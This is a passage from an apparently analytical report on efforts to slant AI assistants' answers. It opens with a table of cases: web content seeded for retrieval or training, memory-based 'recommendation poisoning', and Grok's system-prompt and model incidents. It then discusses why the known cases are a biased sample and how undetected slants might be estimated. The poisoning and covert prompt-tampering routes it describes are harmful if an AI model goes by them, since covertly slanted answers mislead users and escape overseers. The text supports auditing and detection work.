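| Social Design Agency | Public web text, for retrieval or training | About five months for the Armenian sites | Strong, if the files are genuine | None |
| Clock Tower X | Public web text | None needed, since the firm registered the contract | Conclusive: the contract and Parscale's own statements | One cited site; two newsrooms found no citations |
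| Hanover Institute | Public web text | Less than a month after launch | Strong: Piro's advertised service and the design of the site | 404 Media examined the articles, not chatbots' answers |
| Recommendation poisoning | Memory | Unknown | Conclusive: the wording of the links | Varied between assistants; no figures |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Hours | Strong that someone meant it; unclear who or why | Conclusive: many public replies |
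| Grok 4, July 2025 | Probably the weights, with live search | Two days | Weak | Several logs, and xAI's confirmation |

Few documented cases have evidence of both intent and effect. Outsiders leave evidence of intent, such as contracts, plans and links, but they have to work through web pages and memories that may not affect the assistant's answers. People inside the company that runs the assistant can change every answer at once, but the records of why they did so stay with the company. The May 2025 incident comes closest to having both kinds of evidence, but the person responsible and their motive are unknown.

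### Why the known cases are a poor sample

These cases came to light because of a hack, an American law on foreign agents, a review of links in emails, a chatbot that talked to baseball fans about South Africa, and a log that showed Musk's name. No auditor found a hidden slant in any of them by comparing an assistant's answers. The record omits attempts that leave no such traces, so it can't show how many there are.

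Suppose investigators find 90% of clumsy attempts and 1% of careful ones. If there were ten clumsy attempts and no careful ones, they would find nine cases on average. If there were also 50 careful attempts, the average would rise only to 9.5, and the list of known cases would look almost the same.

The poor results of the known attempts therefore don't show that manipulation doesn't work. Nor do they show that many successful ones went undetected, since the list would look the same if no attempt had succeeded. The sample is also skewed by disclosure. Israel's contracts are prominent partly because its contractors registered them in the United States, and a government that paid for the same service without registering would not appear in the files.

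Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some twice, and a similar method might help estimate the number of companies using such instructions. If another email provider ran a search like Microsoft's and found 40 companies, including ten of the 31 Microsoft found, the estimated total would be 31 × 40 / 10 = 124. But this works only if every company is about equally easy to find. Both searches would look for the same words, so both would miss a company that phrased its instruction differently, and the estimate would be too low.

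Developers could better estimate how many slants go undetected by planting harmless ones in test versions of their own assistants and seeing how many their auditors find. If the auditors caught two of ten test slants and four real ones, there might be around 20 real slants in total. With so few tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the number of real slants could be as low as seven or well over 100.
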